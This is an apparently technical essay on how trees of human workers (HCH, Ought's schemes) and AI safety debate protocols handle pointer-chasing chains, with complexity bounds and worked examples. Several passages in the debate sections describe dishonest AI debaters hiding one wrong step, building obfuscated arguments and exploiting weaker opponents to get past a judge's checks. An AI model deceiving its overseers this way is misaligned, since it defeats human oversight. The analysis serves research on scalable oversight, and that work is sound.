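In the schemes that Christiano and Ought describe, any worker can open any part of the input, so the two-party bounds don't apply directly. But each lookup still requires the result of the previous one, so the time a tree of workers takes to follow a chain depends on when workers may ask questions and how much information they may pass on.

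### What workers may read, write and wait for

In a May 2018 presentation, Ought described a setup in which each question has its own workspace and a different person works on it, with a short time limit such as 15 minutes. That person can reply, write notes or ask subquestions. They see only the question, their own notes and the answers to their subquestions.

Workers can put pointers to data in their answers as well as in their questions, so a worker can return something far longer than she could write in the time she has. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, added the condition that workers could use pointers when he guessed what a tree with ten levels could do.

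Questions and answers are short, and most of the examples in the presentation are a sentence or two long. Ought expected short messages to make the work easier to automate and to reduce one kind of security risk, but guessed that the best length was at least slightly greater. Christiano's *universality and security amplification* has the related aim of breaking a big query into less complex pieces so that many agents together are harder to attack than any one of them. Ought wants the visible part of a workspace to have a fixed maximum size, but its taxonomy of these schemes gives no figure in bits, so there is no definite message cap to put into the earlier formulas.

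Workers may wait for one answer before asking the next question. In Ought's multiplication example, the worker's earlier subquestions appear in her workspace with their answers. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that HCH requires time to freeze for a person while a subtree works for them. Ought makes the same simplification, because otherwise the entire tree would have to finish within the top worker's 15 minutes.

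For real people, Ought considers three substitutes:

- Stop the worker's clock while she waits, although this gives her extra time to think.
- Stop the clock and bring in a new worker after each answer, who relies on the written notes.
- Have the worker write a simple program in advance that combines the answers.

Ought prefers to bring in new workers.

No published work appears to apply pointer-chasing bounds to these trees, so any limit on how they follow a chain is inferred from their definitions and from results about other models.

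### Halving a chain

Suppose the chain has 1,024 steps and each worker has time to open 16 entries. The top worker asks where 512 steps lead from entry 1. If the answer is 417, she asks where 512 steps lead from entry 417 and returns that answer as her own. The workers below her split their questions the same way. Six halvings reduce 1,024 steps to 16, which a worker can follow herself. The tree has six levels of splitting above 64 leaf calls, for 127 calls in total.

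The leaf calls have to run one after another, so at 15 minutes each they take 16 hours. A chain of 2,048 steps needs only one more level of splitting but twice as many leaf calls. In HCH, the people in the tree don't notice this delay because their clocks are frozen, but whoever wants the final answer still has to wait.

With Ought's preferred substitute for frozen clocks, the tree is slower than a line of workers. Each of the 63 splitting questions takes three people, one to ask about the first half, one to ask about the second, and one to return the result. Adding the 64 leaf workers makes 253 people, who work in turn. A line of 64 workers gives the same answer if each follows 16 pointers and leaves the next a note of the current entry.

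References to unanswered questions can remove most of this overhead. In Ought's 2018 presentation, a worker who asks a subquestion receives a reference to it. If she can use that reference before the answer arrives, she can ask where 512 steps lead from entry 1, call the unknown answer #1, and ask where 512 steps lead from #1. The workers below can split both questions before anyone has opened a table, which leaves six turns of splitting followed by 64 leaf calls. The leaf calls still have to run one after another, since each starts from the entry number that the previous one finds.

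This also reduces the number of splitting questions people have to handle. Ought suggests saving each response and reusing it whenever the same workspace comes up. A worker who splits a question without opening #1 would do the same thing whatever #1 contains, so one saved response per level is enough, and people handle six splitting questions instead of 63.

### Asking every subquestion at once

Now suppose workers must write out all their subquestions before they see any answers, and can't refer to answers that don't exist yet. A worker who wants to halve a chain doesn't know where the second half starts, so she has to ask about every entry where it could start.

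Suppose each table has 1,000 entries, the chain has 16 steps, and each worker can open only one table entry. The top worker asks where eight steps lead from each of Alice's 1,000 entries. The answer for the worker's starting entry gives the entry eight steps along, and the answer for that entry gives the end of the chain. Each of the 1,000 workers below does the same with four-step questions, the workers below them with two-step questions, and the workers below those with one-step questions. With about 1,000 questions per worker at each of four levels, the tree has about 10¹² leaf calls.

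Almost all of these calls are duplicates, because there are only 5,001 different questions: the original, 1,000 about eight steps, 1,000 about four, 1,000 about two, and 2,000 single lookups. If workers can reuse each other's answers, the tree becomes a form of pointer doubling. This takes order log n rounds in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in the Congested Clique* (2021), where each of n machines holds one step of the chain.

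HCH doesn't include this kind of reuse. Another commenter on Christiano's post, Vaniver, noted that a tree of mathematicians might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. Ought treats saved answers as a way to reduce the work a scheme requires, not to extend what it can do in principle.

Workers can avoid the duplicates without a shared memory if they can ask in stages and return long answers. A worker can ask for a list of where 512 steps lead from every entry, instead of asking 1,000 separate questions. She receives a reference to the list and needs only two lookups in it to find where 1,024 steps lead from entry 1. The worker who makes the 512-step list first asks for a 256-step list, then has 1,000 helpers look up two entries each. This continues down to a 16-step list, which helpers make by opening the original tables. Ought's presentation mentions this kind of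 work, in which a worker applies the same function to every item of a list without needing to know what the function or the list contains.

Workers who must ask all their questions at once can also avoid guessing if each worker opens 16 entries herself and then asks one question about the rest of the chain. This takes few calls, but the tree has one level for every 16 steps.

The strategies compare as follows for 1,024 steps, tables of 1,000 entries and workers who can open 16 entries. The last column includes lookups among other workers' answers.

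| Strategy | Levels of questions | Calls | Lookups one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, questions in order | 7 | 127 | 1,024 |
| Open 16 entries, pass on the rest | 64 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Halving, all questions at once, no reuse | 7 | about 10¹⁸ | 28 |
| Halving, all questions at once, with reuse | 7 | 6,001 | 28 |
| Lists as answers | 8 | 6,007 | 28 |

The last three strategies assume that a worker can ask 1,000 questions. In Ought's thought experiment, a worker can hand out only 100 tasks, so she would need ten helpers to ask 100 questions each, which adds a level to the tree every time.

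Reuse and long answers both reduce the wait from 1,024 lookups to 28, but they need about 50 times as many calls as halving in order. The extra calls need not make the result less reliable. If each call has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, the ordered tree gets all 127 calls right about 28% of the time. The tree with 6,001 calls does equally well, because its answer depends on only 127 of them, assuming the chain doesn't loop. Ought raises the general problem that more calls make a failure somewhere more likely, so a scheme has to improve reliability as well as ability.

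These savings, like those from pointer doubling, depend on having few possible midpoints, here 1,000. Asking the questions in order works even if the midpoint is a page of notes.

### How much a tree must read

When every worker can read the whole input, a lower bound can be on the number of entries workers read instead of the number of bits they send. Canonne and Gur (2017), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, study algorithms that read a small part of a large input in batches, where each batch can depend on the results of earlier ones. One reason to limit the number of batches is that each query may be an inexpensive experiment that takes hours, so running many at once saves time.

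Their main example is pointer chasing in a single list of n pointers. An algorithm that reads one entry per batch can follow the chain with one read per pointer. Using one batch fewer requires at least order n/(k² log n) reads, which Canonne and Gur prove using the two-party problem:

1. Alice and Bob each hold half of the list, and both run the algorithm.
2. When the algorithm reads an entry, its owner sends the value to the other party, which takes about log n bits.
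3. All the reads in a batch fit into one round of messages.
4. An algorithm with too few batches and too few reads would therefore give Alice and Bob a protocol that Nisan and Wigderson's bound rules out.

The paper's main theorem gives a stronger bound, of order n, for a related problem in which the algorithm tests whether an encoded list has a certain property. However, its proof relies on the lemma with the weaker bound. For a fixed number of steps, the two bounds differ by a factor of log n.

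Canonne and Gur also find the jump in a problem that isn't built out of pointers: testing whether a network with few links per node is free of certain short cycles. For a fixed k, an algorithm with k rounds of adaptivity (k + 1 batches) needs a number of reads that doesn't depend on the size of the network. With one round fewer, the number of reads grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of nodes.

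The same argument should apply to a tree of workers. Alice and Bob learn the contents of every entry that any worker opens, so they can work out all the questions and answers themselves. The bound therefore holds even if the workers communicate without limit. It limits only how many entries they open in total and how many of those lookups have to happen in sequence.

This limits recursion depth for trees whose workers ask all their subquestions at once. A worker's lookups can depend on the workers above her, through the question she receives, or on answers from the workers below her. They can't depend on the lookups of another worker whose subquestion came from the same person. Any sequence of dependent lookups therefore stays on one path from the top of the tree to the bottom. If each worker opens at most 16 entries, a tree with L levels needs at most 16L batches.

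A chain of 1,024 steps therefore needs 64 levels unless the workers also open entries that may turn out to be irrelevant. The computer-verified theorem on rounds and reads, described earlier, gives the minimum number of entries they must open. Suppose each step has its own table of 1,000 entries. With 64 levels, the workers need to open only 1,024 entries. With 63 levels, they have 1,008 batches and must open at least 17,008 entries in the worst case. If only the leaf workers open the tables, there are 16 batches, and the minimum is 1,008,016 of the 1,024,000 entries. Halving with all questions asked at once and answers reused achieves this minimum.

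The limit doesn't apply to halving when the questions are asked in order. That tree has only seven levels, but its 1,024 lookups happen in sequence because each subquestion can wait for the answer to the previous one. Pointer-chasing bounds therefore constrain recursion depth only if subquestions can't wait for earlier answers. Otherwise, the bounds constrain the tree's running time, which can't be determined from its number of levels.

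### Several lookups in one round

Whether a chain takes many rounds also depends on what a worker can do within a round. In the massively parallel model from the previous section, a machine receives its messages at the start of a round and can't request more data until the next one. Behnezhad, Łącki and colleagues relax this rule in *Massively Parallel Computation via Remote Memory Access* (2019). Machines write their messages to a shared store, and in the next round any machine can read any part of it. Each read can depend on the results of earlier reads in the same round. A machine with memory for S words can make on the order of S reads, so it can follow about S pointers in a round.

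This makes it much easier to tell one cycle from two. Behnezhad and colleagues sample the nodes at random. From each sampled node, a machine walks along the cycle in both directions until it reaches another sampled node, then replaces the path between them with a single link. With a million nodes and 1,000 words of memory per machine, the sample contains about one node in 32, so about 32,000 nodes remain after one round and about 1,000 after two. Constants aside, the remaining nodes then fit on one machine, which finishes the task in a third round, whereas pointer doubling takes about 20 doublings.

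If each machine's memory is a fixed power of n, the number of rounds stays constant as n grows. The one-versus-two-cycles conjecture is therefore false in this model, though it may still be true in the ordinary one. *New lower bounds for Massively Parallel Computation from query complexity* (2020) proves, without any unproven assumption, that this number of rounds is optimal up to a constant for any number of machines.

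A person who opens 16 entries in 15 minutes is doing the same kind of adaptive reading on a small scale. This reduces the chain of 1,024 steps from 1,024 rounds to 64, but the 1,024 lookups must still happen one after another. Behnezhad and colleagues argue that their model is realistic because a machine on a fast network can read another machine's memory in about one to three microseconds, so a thousand lookups in a row take only a few milliseconds. At one minute per lookup, a person would need 17 hours for the whole chain. Counting rounds is reasonable for machines with fast access to data, but for people the number of lookups matters more.

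Machines can only read the shared store during a round. One reason is that if they could also write to it, they could wait for each other's results within a round, and that waiting would not add to the round count. HCH allows such uncounted waiting when it freezes a person's clock, so a tree that returns its answer "immediately" in HCH can take many rounds in a model where waiting counts.

### Replacing subtrees with trained models

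In its 2018 presentation, Ought accepts trees that require a very large amount of computation as long as each step is correct, because iterated amplification would eventually produce models that imitate whole subtrees with little computation. After n repetitions, a fast model would replace a tree with a size on the order of 2ⁿ.

The first model might follow 16 steps of a pointer chain in one call. A person who calls it twice can follow 32, and training then produces a model that can do this in one call. After six such rounds, a single call covers all 1,024 steps.

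This saves time only if the final model can follow 1,024 pointers faster than one at a time, in tables it has never seen before. If it opens the entries in order, the lookups are still sequential. A transformer can use the equivalent of pointer doubling if the tables fit into its input, but if the one-versus-two-cycles conjecture is true, longer chains need more layers or a much wider network. Repeated training of a fixed-size model would then stop working at some chain length, even if each person in the tree splits every question correctly. Ought also said that training would almost certainly fail in some domains, even with much better machine learning than existed in 2018.

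## Debate and the cost of checking a chain

Every method described so far has to find the end of the chain. Checking an answer is much easier when it comes with its path, because each party then knows which entries to open, and the lower bounds on rounds no longer apply. In a debate, the judge needs to open only one entry.

### When somebody supplies the path

Suppose a third person can see both tables in the eight-entry example and announces that the chain runs 3, 6, 2, 5. Alice checks that her entry 1 holds a 3 and her entry 6 holds a 2. At the same time, Bob checks that his entry 3 holds a 6 and his entry 2 holds a 5. Each then sends one bit to report whether their steps are right. If both report success, the answer must be correct, because every entry holds exactly one number, so only one path from entry 1 can pass all the checks.

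This is an example of nondeterministic communication. *Non-Deterministic Communication Complexity of Regular Languages* (2008) defines it using a third player, called God, who gives both parties a proof. The parties check the proof by communicating, and its bits count towards the total communication.

For n = 2²⁰ and k = 32, the path takes 640 bits and the two replies add two more. Alice and Bob would send about as many bits if they followed the chain themselves, but they would need 32 rounds, while the replies take at most two rounds. By Viola's bound, a deterministic protocol without the path must send more than 131,072 bits to save even one round.

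Alice and Bob still open all 32 entries between them. A person overseeing an AI system would like to open far fewer, but spot checks don't work well on a chain. A dishonest system can follow the chain correctly up to some step, write one wrong pointer, and follow the tables correctly from there. The other 31 steps pass inspection, so a judge who checks one step at random finds the error about 3% of the time. To find it 95% of the time, she has to check 31 of the 32 steps.

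*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) discusses a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method for checking a single untrusted system can avoid this problem in general. If a computation makes many queries to a random source and its result depends on every answer, as with a chain through random tables, the judge has to check every query.

Chen and colleagues give methods for two kinds of exception. If the result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the answers are wrong, on the order of 1/ε spot checks can be enough. If the data are encoded as a low-degree polynomial, the judge needs only one query to the encoded data, although this protects her only against cheaters with limited computing power. Any database can be encoded this way, so the second method could in principle cover pointer tables, but it is much less clear how to encode a person's judgement.

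### An opponent who names one step

In cross-examination, one debater writes out the path and an opponent names a step as wrong. For the chain of 32 steps, the judge reads:

- five bits for the number of the step,
- 20 bits for the pointer before it,
- 20 bits for the pointer after it,
- 20 bits for the table entry itself.

She reads 65 bits in total, about a tenth of the path. She would read 70 bits for 1,024 steps and 80 bits for a million.

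An honest debater always wins if both debaters can look up entries. If the stated end of the chain is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps from entry 1 lead to the correct end. The opponent names that step, and the judge checks it against the table and finds a different number. If the whole path is correct, any step the opponent names will pass the check.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a more flexible form of cross-examination, developed to deal with ambiguous statements. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no access to the later debate, so a dishonest debater must settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. For a chain, the opponent could ask one copy for the sixteenth pointer and another for the seventeenth, without anyone writing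 out the rest of the path.

### Bisecting the path

The debaters can also find the disputed step by repeatedly halving the path. In the eight-entry example, the first debater might falsely claim that four steps from entry 1 lead to 4.

1. The first debater states that two steps lead to 6.
2. The opponent follows two steps, also reaches 6, and therefore disputes the second half, the claim that two steps from 6 lead to 4.
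3. The first debater states that one step from 6 leads to 7.
4. The opponent looks up Alice's entry 6, finds a 2, and disputes this step.
5. The judge opens the same entry and rules for the opponent.

If a claim about a stretch of the chain is false, the claim about at least one of its halves must also be false, whatever midpoint the first debater states. To find a false half, the opponent only has to check the midpoint. The opponent disputes the first half if the midpoint is wrong and the second half if it is right.

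A chain of 32 steps takes five halvings, or ten turns after the initial answer. The judge again reads 65 bits, with the opponent's five choices replacing the step number. The debaters write 125 bits for the answer, five midpoints and five choices, compared with 645 for the full path and the step number. For a million steps, bisection takes about 440 bits over 40 turns, while the full path takes 21 million bits in one message.

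### How few bits a judge can read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues study debate query complexity, the fewest bits a judge must read to decide correctly on every input. One debater argues that a yes-or-no function of the input equals 0, and the other that it equals 1. Both have unlimited computing power, and they take turns adding bits to a transcript of any length. The judge may read any bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each one after seeing the last.

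The main tool applies cross-examination to a circuit of two-input gates that computes the function. The first debater, who argues for 0, writes down the value of every gate. The opponent names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or points out that the output gate has the value 1. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log(size) bits, and then three more bits for its claimed value and its two inputs. Everyone knows the circuit, so she can tell whether the gate is right. The debate query complexity is therefore at most log(size) + 3.

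For the parity of the last pointer in the running example, this bound is lower than 65 bits. A circuit that selects one of 2²⁰ entries of 20 bits needs about 63 million gates, so 32 lookups need about two billion. The judge reads only 34 bits because she checks a single gate instead of a whole lookup. However, the first debater has to write two billion bits.

The same circuit is about 1,280 gates deep, because the lookups happen one after another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a bound based on depth, for a protocol in which the debaters walk down the circuit from its output and the judge reads every choice they make. For this circuit, the judge would read about 1,281 bits. With cross-examination, how much the judge reads depends on the circuit's size, not its depth.

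However, the judge can't read many fewer than 34 bits and still be sure of the right answer. A judge who reads ℓ bits can choose among fewer than 2^ℓ positions over all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of N input bits, those positions must include all N, so she must read at least log N bits. The two tables contain about 42 million bits, any of which can affect the answer, so the debate query complexity of this problem is between 26 and 34. Letting the judge choose at random what to read barely helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that she still needs at least log N − 3 bits to be right two thirds of the time.

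They also show that stronger lower bounds would be hard to prove. If an explicit function in the class NP required log N + 6 bits, it would need circuits with at least eight gates per input bit. The best known lower bound for such functions is about five.

The paper's main theorem is that a judge who reads order log N bits can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. These are the functions that a computer can compute with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, given a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the length of the input. Irving and his co-authors had already shown that debates with a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. In the new proof, the first debater also writes out the judge's own computation, so the real judge checks just one gate of it. Conversely, a judge who reads so few bits has a polynomial number of possible questions,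 and a table of them can serve as the advice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits requires only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This is the base-2 logarithm of a million, but the theorem allows any constant multiple of it. If the judge's original computation has N³ gates, for example, the proof gives about 63 queries, which would still take very little of a person's time.

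### What the debaters still have to do

In a debate, the judge does not have to follow the chain, but the first debater still must follow it to write an honest path. This takes 32 lookups in a row, or far more lookups in total with pointer doubling. If the debater is a team of workers with separate tables and short messages, the two-party bounds apply to that team.

The opponent's task depends on the form of the debate. If the full path is written out, the opponent knows which 32 entries to open and can check them all in parallel. In a bisection, the opponent sees only the midpoints and has to follow the chain. For 32 steps this takes up to 31 lookups one after another (16, then 8, 4, 2 and 1). Bisection therefore requires less writing but makes the opponent's work sequential too.

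The original theory of debate assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dropped this assumption for the honest side. If a computation takes T steps, an honest debater needs only on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements the judge needs does not grow with T.

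In this model, a human judgement is the answer to a question that only a person can settle, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debaters use their training to predict what people would say, and only the judge's questions go to people. Someone could therefore train a system to write long contracts by checking just one disputed passage in each debate. After training, no human judgements are collected, and users accept an output unless the opponent objects.

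This works best if people always give the same answer to the same question. If their answers vary, the first debater must state the probability of each answer, and small errors can add up along the chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this accumulation with a number K. If each answer's probability changes by at most δ, the final probability changes by at most Kδ. The debate then needs on the order of K² human judgements, which is fewer than checking the whole chain only if K is well below √T.

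If every answer in a chain matters, K can be close to the chain's length, and the theorem then offers no saving. The constants are also large. In the protocol as written, the judge collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question even when K is 1. A computer-verified version uses different constants.

### When nobody can locate the error

The main objection to debate comes from Barnes and Christiano, who found that dishonest debaters could often construct what they call obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that such an argument contains an error, but neither knows where. The honest side can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

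Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater nevertheless claims that it has no prime factors below some number X, and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and almost every piece the judge looks at will contain no factors.

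Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest one. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, where the false arguments looked much like the true ones. They also describe a general strategy for the dishonest debater, who picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After many rounds, the debater either is defending a true statement or has many false ones to build on.

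A pointer chain avoids the problem because the opponent can check each step with one lookup. An opponent with enough lookups to follow the chain can also find the mistake.

This changes if the steps are hard to check. Suppose the entry to open next depends on whether a 617-digit number has a prime factor in a certain range. The first debater can write "no factor" at every such step, and the opponent can't tell which of these statements is false. Neither debater can audit the path, even though it has no more steps than before.

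Long chains are also a problem when the debaters have unequal resources. Suppose the first debater can follow 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, and the opponent can follow only 2³⁰. The first debater writes one wrong pointer at a random place and states midpoints that fit the resulting path. At each halving, the opponent has to guess which half contains the error. After ten halvings, the remaining stretch is short enough for the opponent to follow, but the chance of having guessed right every time is only 1 in 1,024. Chen and colleagues criticise debate for assuming that the debaters have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful.

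The theorem on doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring the first debater to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the paper, explains why this may take too much work. An AI system might solve a problem in 1,000 steps by using rules of thumb that no person can evaluate. If each step expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge, the full argument has a million steps. The first debater could do much less work by writing the 1,000 original steps and expanding only the one the opponent chooses. But if the debaters can't tell which of the original steps is wrong, the opponent doesn't know which to choose.

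The post suggests letting the opponent test whether the first debater can answer such questions. In the factoring example, the opponent could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of the first debater about the result. If the copy claims there are no factors, the opponent can prove it wrong. But the opponent needs test questions that look just like the real ones and whose answers it knows, and the post gives a problem based on cryptographic hash functions for which nobody can easily produce such questions. A reader also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know", and the reply conceded that nobody knew how to make this protocol work.

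### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) responds to the objection with a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the error. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only gives a probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. At the last level, the judge compares the probability with a human judgement.

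Suppose the prover hides one false statement among 100 subclaims, and neither side knows which one it is. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only one percentage point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it exposes, so hiding the false statement earns it almost nothing.

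The paper proves that for any prover there is an estimator that does nearly this well on average, using only somewhat more computation than the prover. However, the bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly as 4^q, where q is the number of subclaims per level, so q has to stay small. The proof also shows that the estimator exists only by constructing it from the true answers, so in practice training would have to find it some other way.

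An honest prover also needs a condition called stability, which requires that changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε, where ρ is 1/2 in the main theorem. Without stability, a dishonest estimator could be badly wrong about the conclusion while only slightly wrong about each subclaim, leaving the prover no large error to point to. Stability isn't needed to stop a dishonest prover, so if it fails, the usual result is that a correct argument loses.

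Pointer chains are not stable. If the estimator lowers the probability of each of 32 correct steps from 100% to 99%, the probability that the whole path is correct falls to about 72.5%, while stability would allow a drop of only half a percentage point. Splitting the path into two halves doesn't make it stable either, because lowering both to 99% reduces the probability of the conclusion to about 98%. This instability matters for chains of uncertain judgements, where obfuscation is a threat, but not for ordinary tables, where cross-examination already works.

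Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose taking a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence for each judgement. Suppose there are five copies of each pointer table, with independent errors. If the estimator lowers all 160 probabilities to 99%, the probability that every majority is right falls by only about 0.03 percentage points, well within the limit. With three copies, it would fall by almost a full point, which exceeds the limit. The estimator can't handle anywhere near 160 subclaims at once, so the paper spreads such votes over several levels with few subclaims each. The protocol can't check whether the pieces of evidence are independent, and if they share the same error, the majority may be wrong despite high confidence.

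*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a more recent protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for every question instead of on average over many. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent wins immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

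For example, suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and the first debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers listed as supporting it do not, so checking a random paper from that list finds an error at least a quarter of the time. If the first debater says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong listing could reverse the conclusion, and the opponent can reject the argument as too sensitive.

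The paper measures this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ (a different quantity from the ρ in the stability condition). In the two-thirds example, ρ is 4. With d levels of subclaims, the opponent catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can succeed with substantially fewer than ρᵈ queries.

A path is correct only if all of its steps are, so for 32 steps ρ is 32. If the debaters halve the path instead, ρ is 2 at each of five levels, and 2⁵ is also 32. The lower bound counts the opponent's queries together with the judge's, so it is consistent with cross-examination, in which the judge makes a single lookup but the opponent opens up to 32 entries to find the wrong step. The judge and an honest opponent together must therefore check a number of steps proportional to the length of the path.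 For table lookups this is about as much work as following the chain, but if each step needs an expert's judgement, it may be more than the opponent can do.

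## Which tasks behave like random pointers

Even if a judge doesn't have to follow the chain, someone on the team does. Whether the team can do this in fewer rounds than the chain has steps depends on how many bits it takes to describe where the second half leads from every possible starting point. For a random table, this description is about as long as the table itself, but for many other tasks it takes a few bits, so the workers on the second half don't have to wait for the first.

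### The size of a summary

A summary of a stretch of the chain must cover every entry where the stretch could start. If there are M possible summaries, specifying one takes log M bits.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a minimum length for the summary of one random step. Faye knows a function f and Grace knows a function g, both on n items, and Xavier wants to know f(g(x)). Grace may tell Xavier as much as she likes, but Faye can't hear her. Xavier can therefore learn g(x) and needs only one value of f, but Faye doesn't know which one.

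Faye could hold any of nⁿ functions. If her message is shorter than n log n bits, two functions must produce the same message, and Xavier will sometimes be wrong about one of them. For a million items, n log n is about 20 million bits. If Grace could speak to Faye first, 20 bits from each would be enough. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) gives the same n log n figure for a two-party version in which the answer must always be right.

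The guarantee is weaker if Xavier may make mistakes. If Faye sends half of the required bits, he is wrong at least a sixth of the time on random functions, by Peng and colleagues' lemma. If she simply sends half of the values, he is wrong about half the time. For very short messages, the lemma guarantees an error rate of only a third, although he would then be guessing among a million values almost every time.

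Other tasks need much shorter summaries:

| Task | What a worker reports about a stretch | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of a list of bits | whether the number of ones is odd | 1 |
| Swaps in the order of five objects | the combined rearrangement | 7 |
| Counting ones among 500,000 bits | the count | 19 |
| A list of chess moves | which square each square's contents came from | about 385 |
| Random table of a million entries | the end point for every entry | up to 20 million |
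| Repeated 256-bit hashing | the end point for every possible value | about 2²⁶⁴ |

The number of possible states does not determine the size of a summary. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but suppose each move names only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Ignoring castling, promotion and en passant, a worker who has never seen the board can summarize a series of moves by reporting, for example, that whatever stood on e2 is now on e5. Each of the 64 squares ends up either empty or holding whatever started on one of the 64 squares. That makes 65 possibilities per square, so the summary takes about 385 bits for any number of moves. A random table has far fewer states than chess, but its summary is much longer because no rule relates where different entries lead.

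### Parity and recall

Parity is the simplest task to divide. Each agent reports one bit, and pairs of reports combine in a tree. This is the state-tracking method from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, and its depth is of order N/w + log w for N changes and w agents. That depth depends on each agent holding an unbroken stretch of the list and on the changes having a fixed, finite set of possible effects.

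The N/w term comes from reading the list, not from communication. Two parties with unlimited computing power can compute the parity of a list split between them by sending one bit each. But in the paper's model of a transformer, the total number of steps needed to compute parity is at least proportional to the length of the list, however many agents share the steps, so 100 agents can reduce the depth by at most a factor of about 100.

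An answer can be unreliable even when the summary is short. Suppose 100 agents each report the parity of 100 bits, another agent combines the reports, and each of these 101 calls has an independent 1% chance of giving the wrong bit. The final answer is wrong whenever an odd number of calls fail. By a formula in the same paper, this happens 43.5% of the time, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

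Recall, which means finding the value for a given key, needs even less coordination. Every agent sees the key and searches its own share, and the one that finds the value sends it to a manager. Both depth and communication stay constant as the input grows. Faye had to prepare for the same kind of lookup, but here the agent with the fact knows which item to look up.

Extra agents let a team search a larger input for a key, but they don't make the search faster. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if a task needs only constant communication however finely the input is divided, a single agent can solve it in constant depth. Reducing depth by more than a constant amount therefore requires more than constant communication.

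### Processes that forget where they started

A process with a huge number of states can still be easy to divide if its starting point soon stops mattering. Suppose each step halves the gap between any two values. After 20 steps, a gap of 1 has shrunk to about one millionth, so a worker who starts the second half from a guess will soon be nearly right. If each step doubles the gap instead, after 20 steps an error of one millionth has grown to about 1, so even a close guess is useless.

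*Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and Zoltowski, 2025) measures predictability with the largest Lyapunov exponent, which describes how fast small gaps between nearby trajectories grow or shrink. Its method treats the whole sequence of states as the unknown in an optimisation problem and adjusts all the states together. For a predictable process, in which gaps shrink, T steps take at most order (log T)² time, or about 400 units for a million steps, ignoring constants. For a chaotic process, the adjustments converge too slowly to be useful.

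*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) explains where the two logarithms come from. If gaps always shrink, the process is equivalent to a stack of order log T linear layers, and each layer takes order log T time using the same kind of pairwise merging as parity. Merging works because any sequence of linear steps combines into a single linear step. For a state of ten numbers, 110 numbers describe that combined step (a ten-by-ten table of coefficients and ten constants), however long the sequence is.

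The same work cites order-of-magnitude speed-ups for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods in which each random step starts from the result of the previous one. It does not settle what makes a particular method predictable enough for this to work.

Paths through random tables also gradually lose information about where they started, because two paths that reach the same entry at the same step stay together. If each step has its own random table of a million entries, the million possible starting points still lead to about 158,000 different places after ten steps, and all the paths merge only after about two million steps. If no two entries in the same table point to the same place, the paths never merge.

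### Functions built to resist shortcuts

Cryptographers design some functions that nobody should be able to compute much faster by working in parallel. The simplest method is to apply a hash function to its own output many times. A hash function turns its input into a random-looking string of fixed length, and there are far too many possible strings to compute all their hashes in advance.

Repeated hashing takes a long time, yet a team needs almost no communication to do it. As *On the Hardness of Massively Parallel Computation* explains, a machine in the massively parallel model may query the random function any number of times within a round. One machine can therefore compute the whole chain alone in a single round.

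To force the machines to communicate, the paper uses an input too large for any one machine to hold and makes each step depend on a block of it. In the simpler construction described earlier, the blocks come in a fixed order, so a machine that holds the next 1,000 blocks can take 1,000 steps in one round.

In the harder construction, the random function determines the next block. A machine that holds half of the blocks can continue with probability one half at each step, so its chance of taking 20 steps in a row is about one in a million. Adding machines helps a little. If 1,000 machines hold different random halves and all receive the current state, the one that gets furthest will typically take about ten steps.

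The paper proves that a chain of T steps takes at least about T/log² T rounds if each machine's memory is smaller than the input by some constant factor. This holds even if the machines together hold many copies of the input. For 2²⁰ steps, the formula gives about 2,600 rounds, while the estimate from the reasoning about lucky machines is roughly 100,000.

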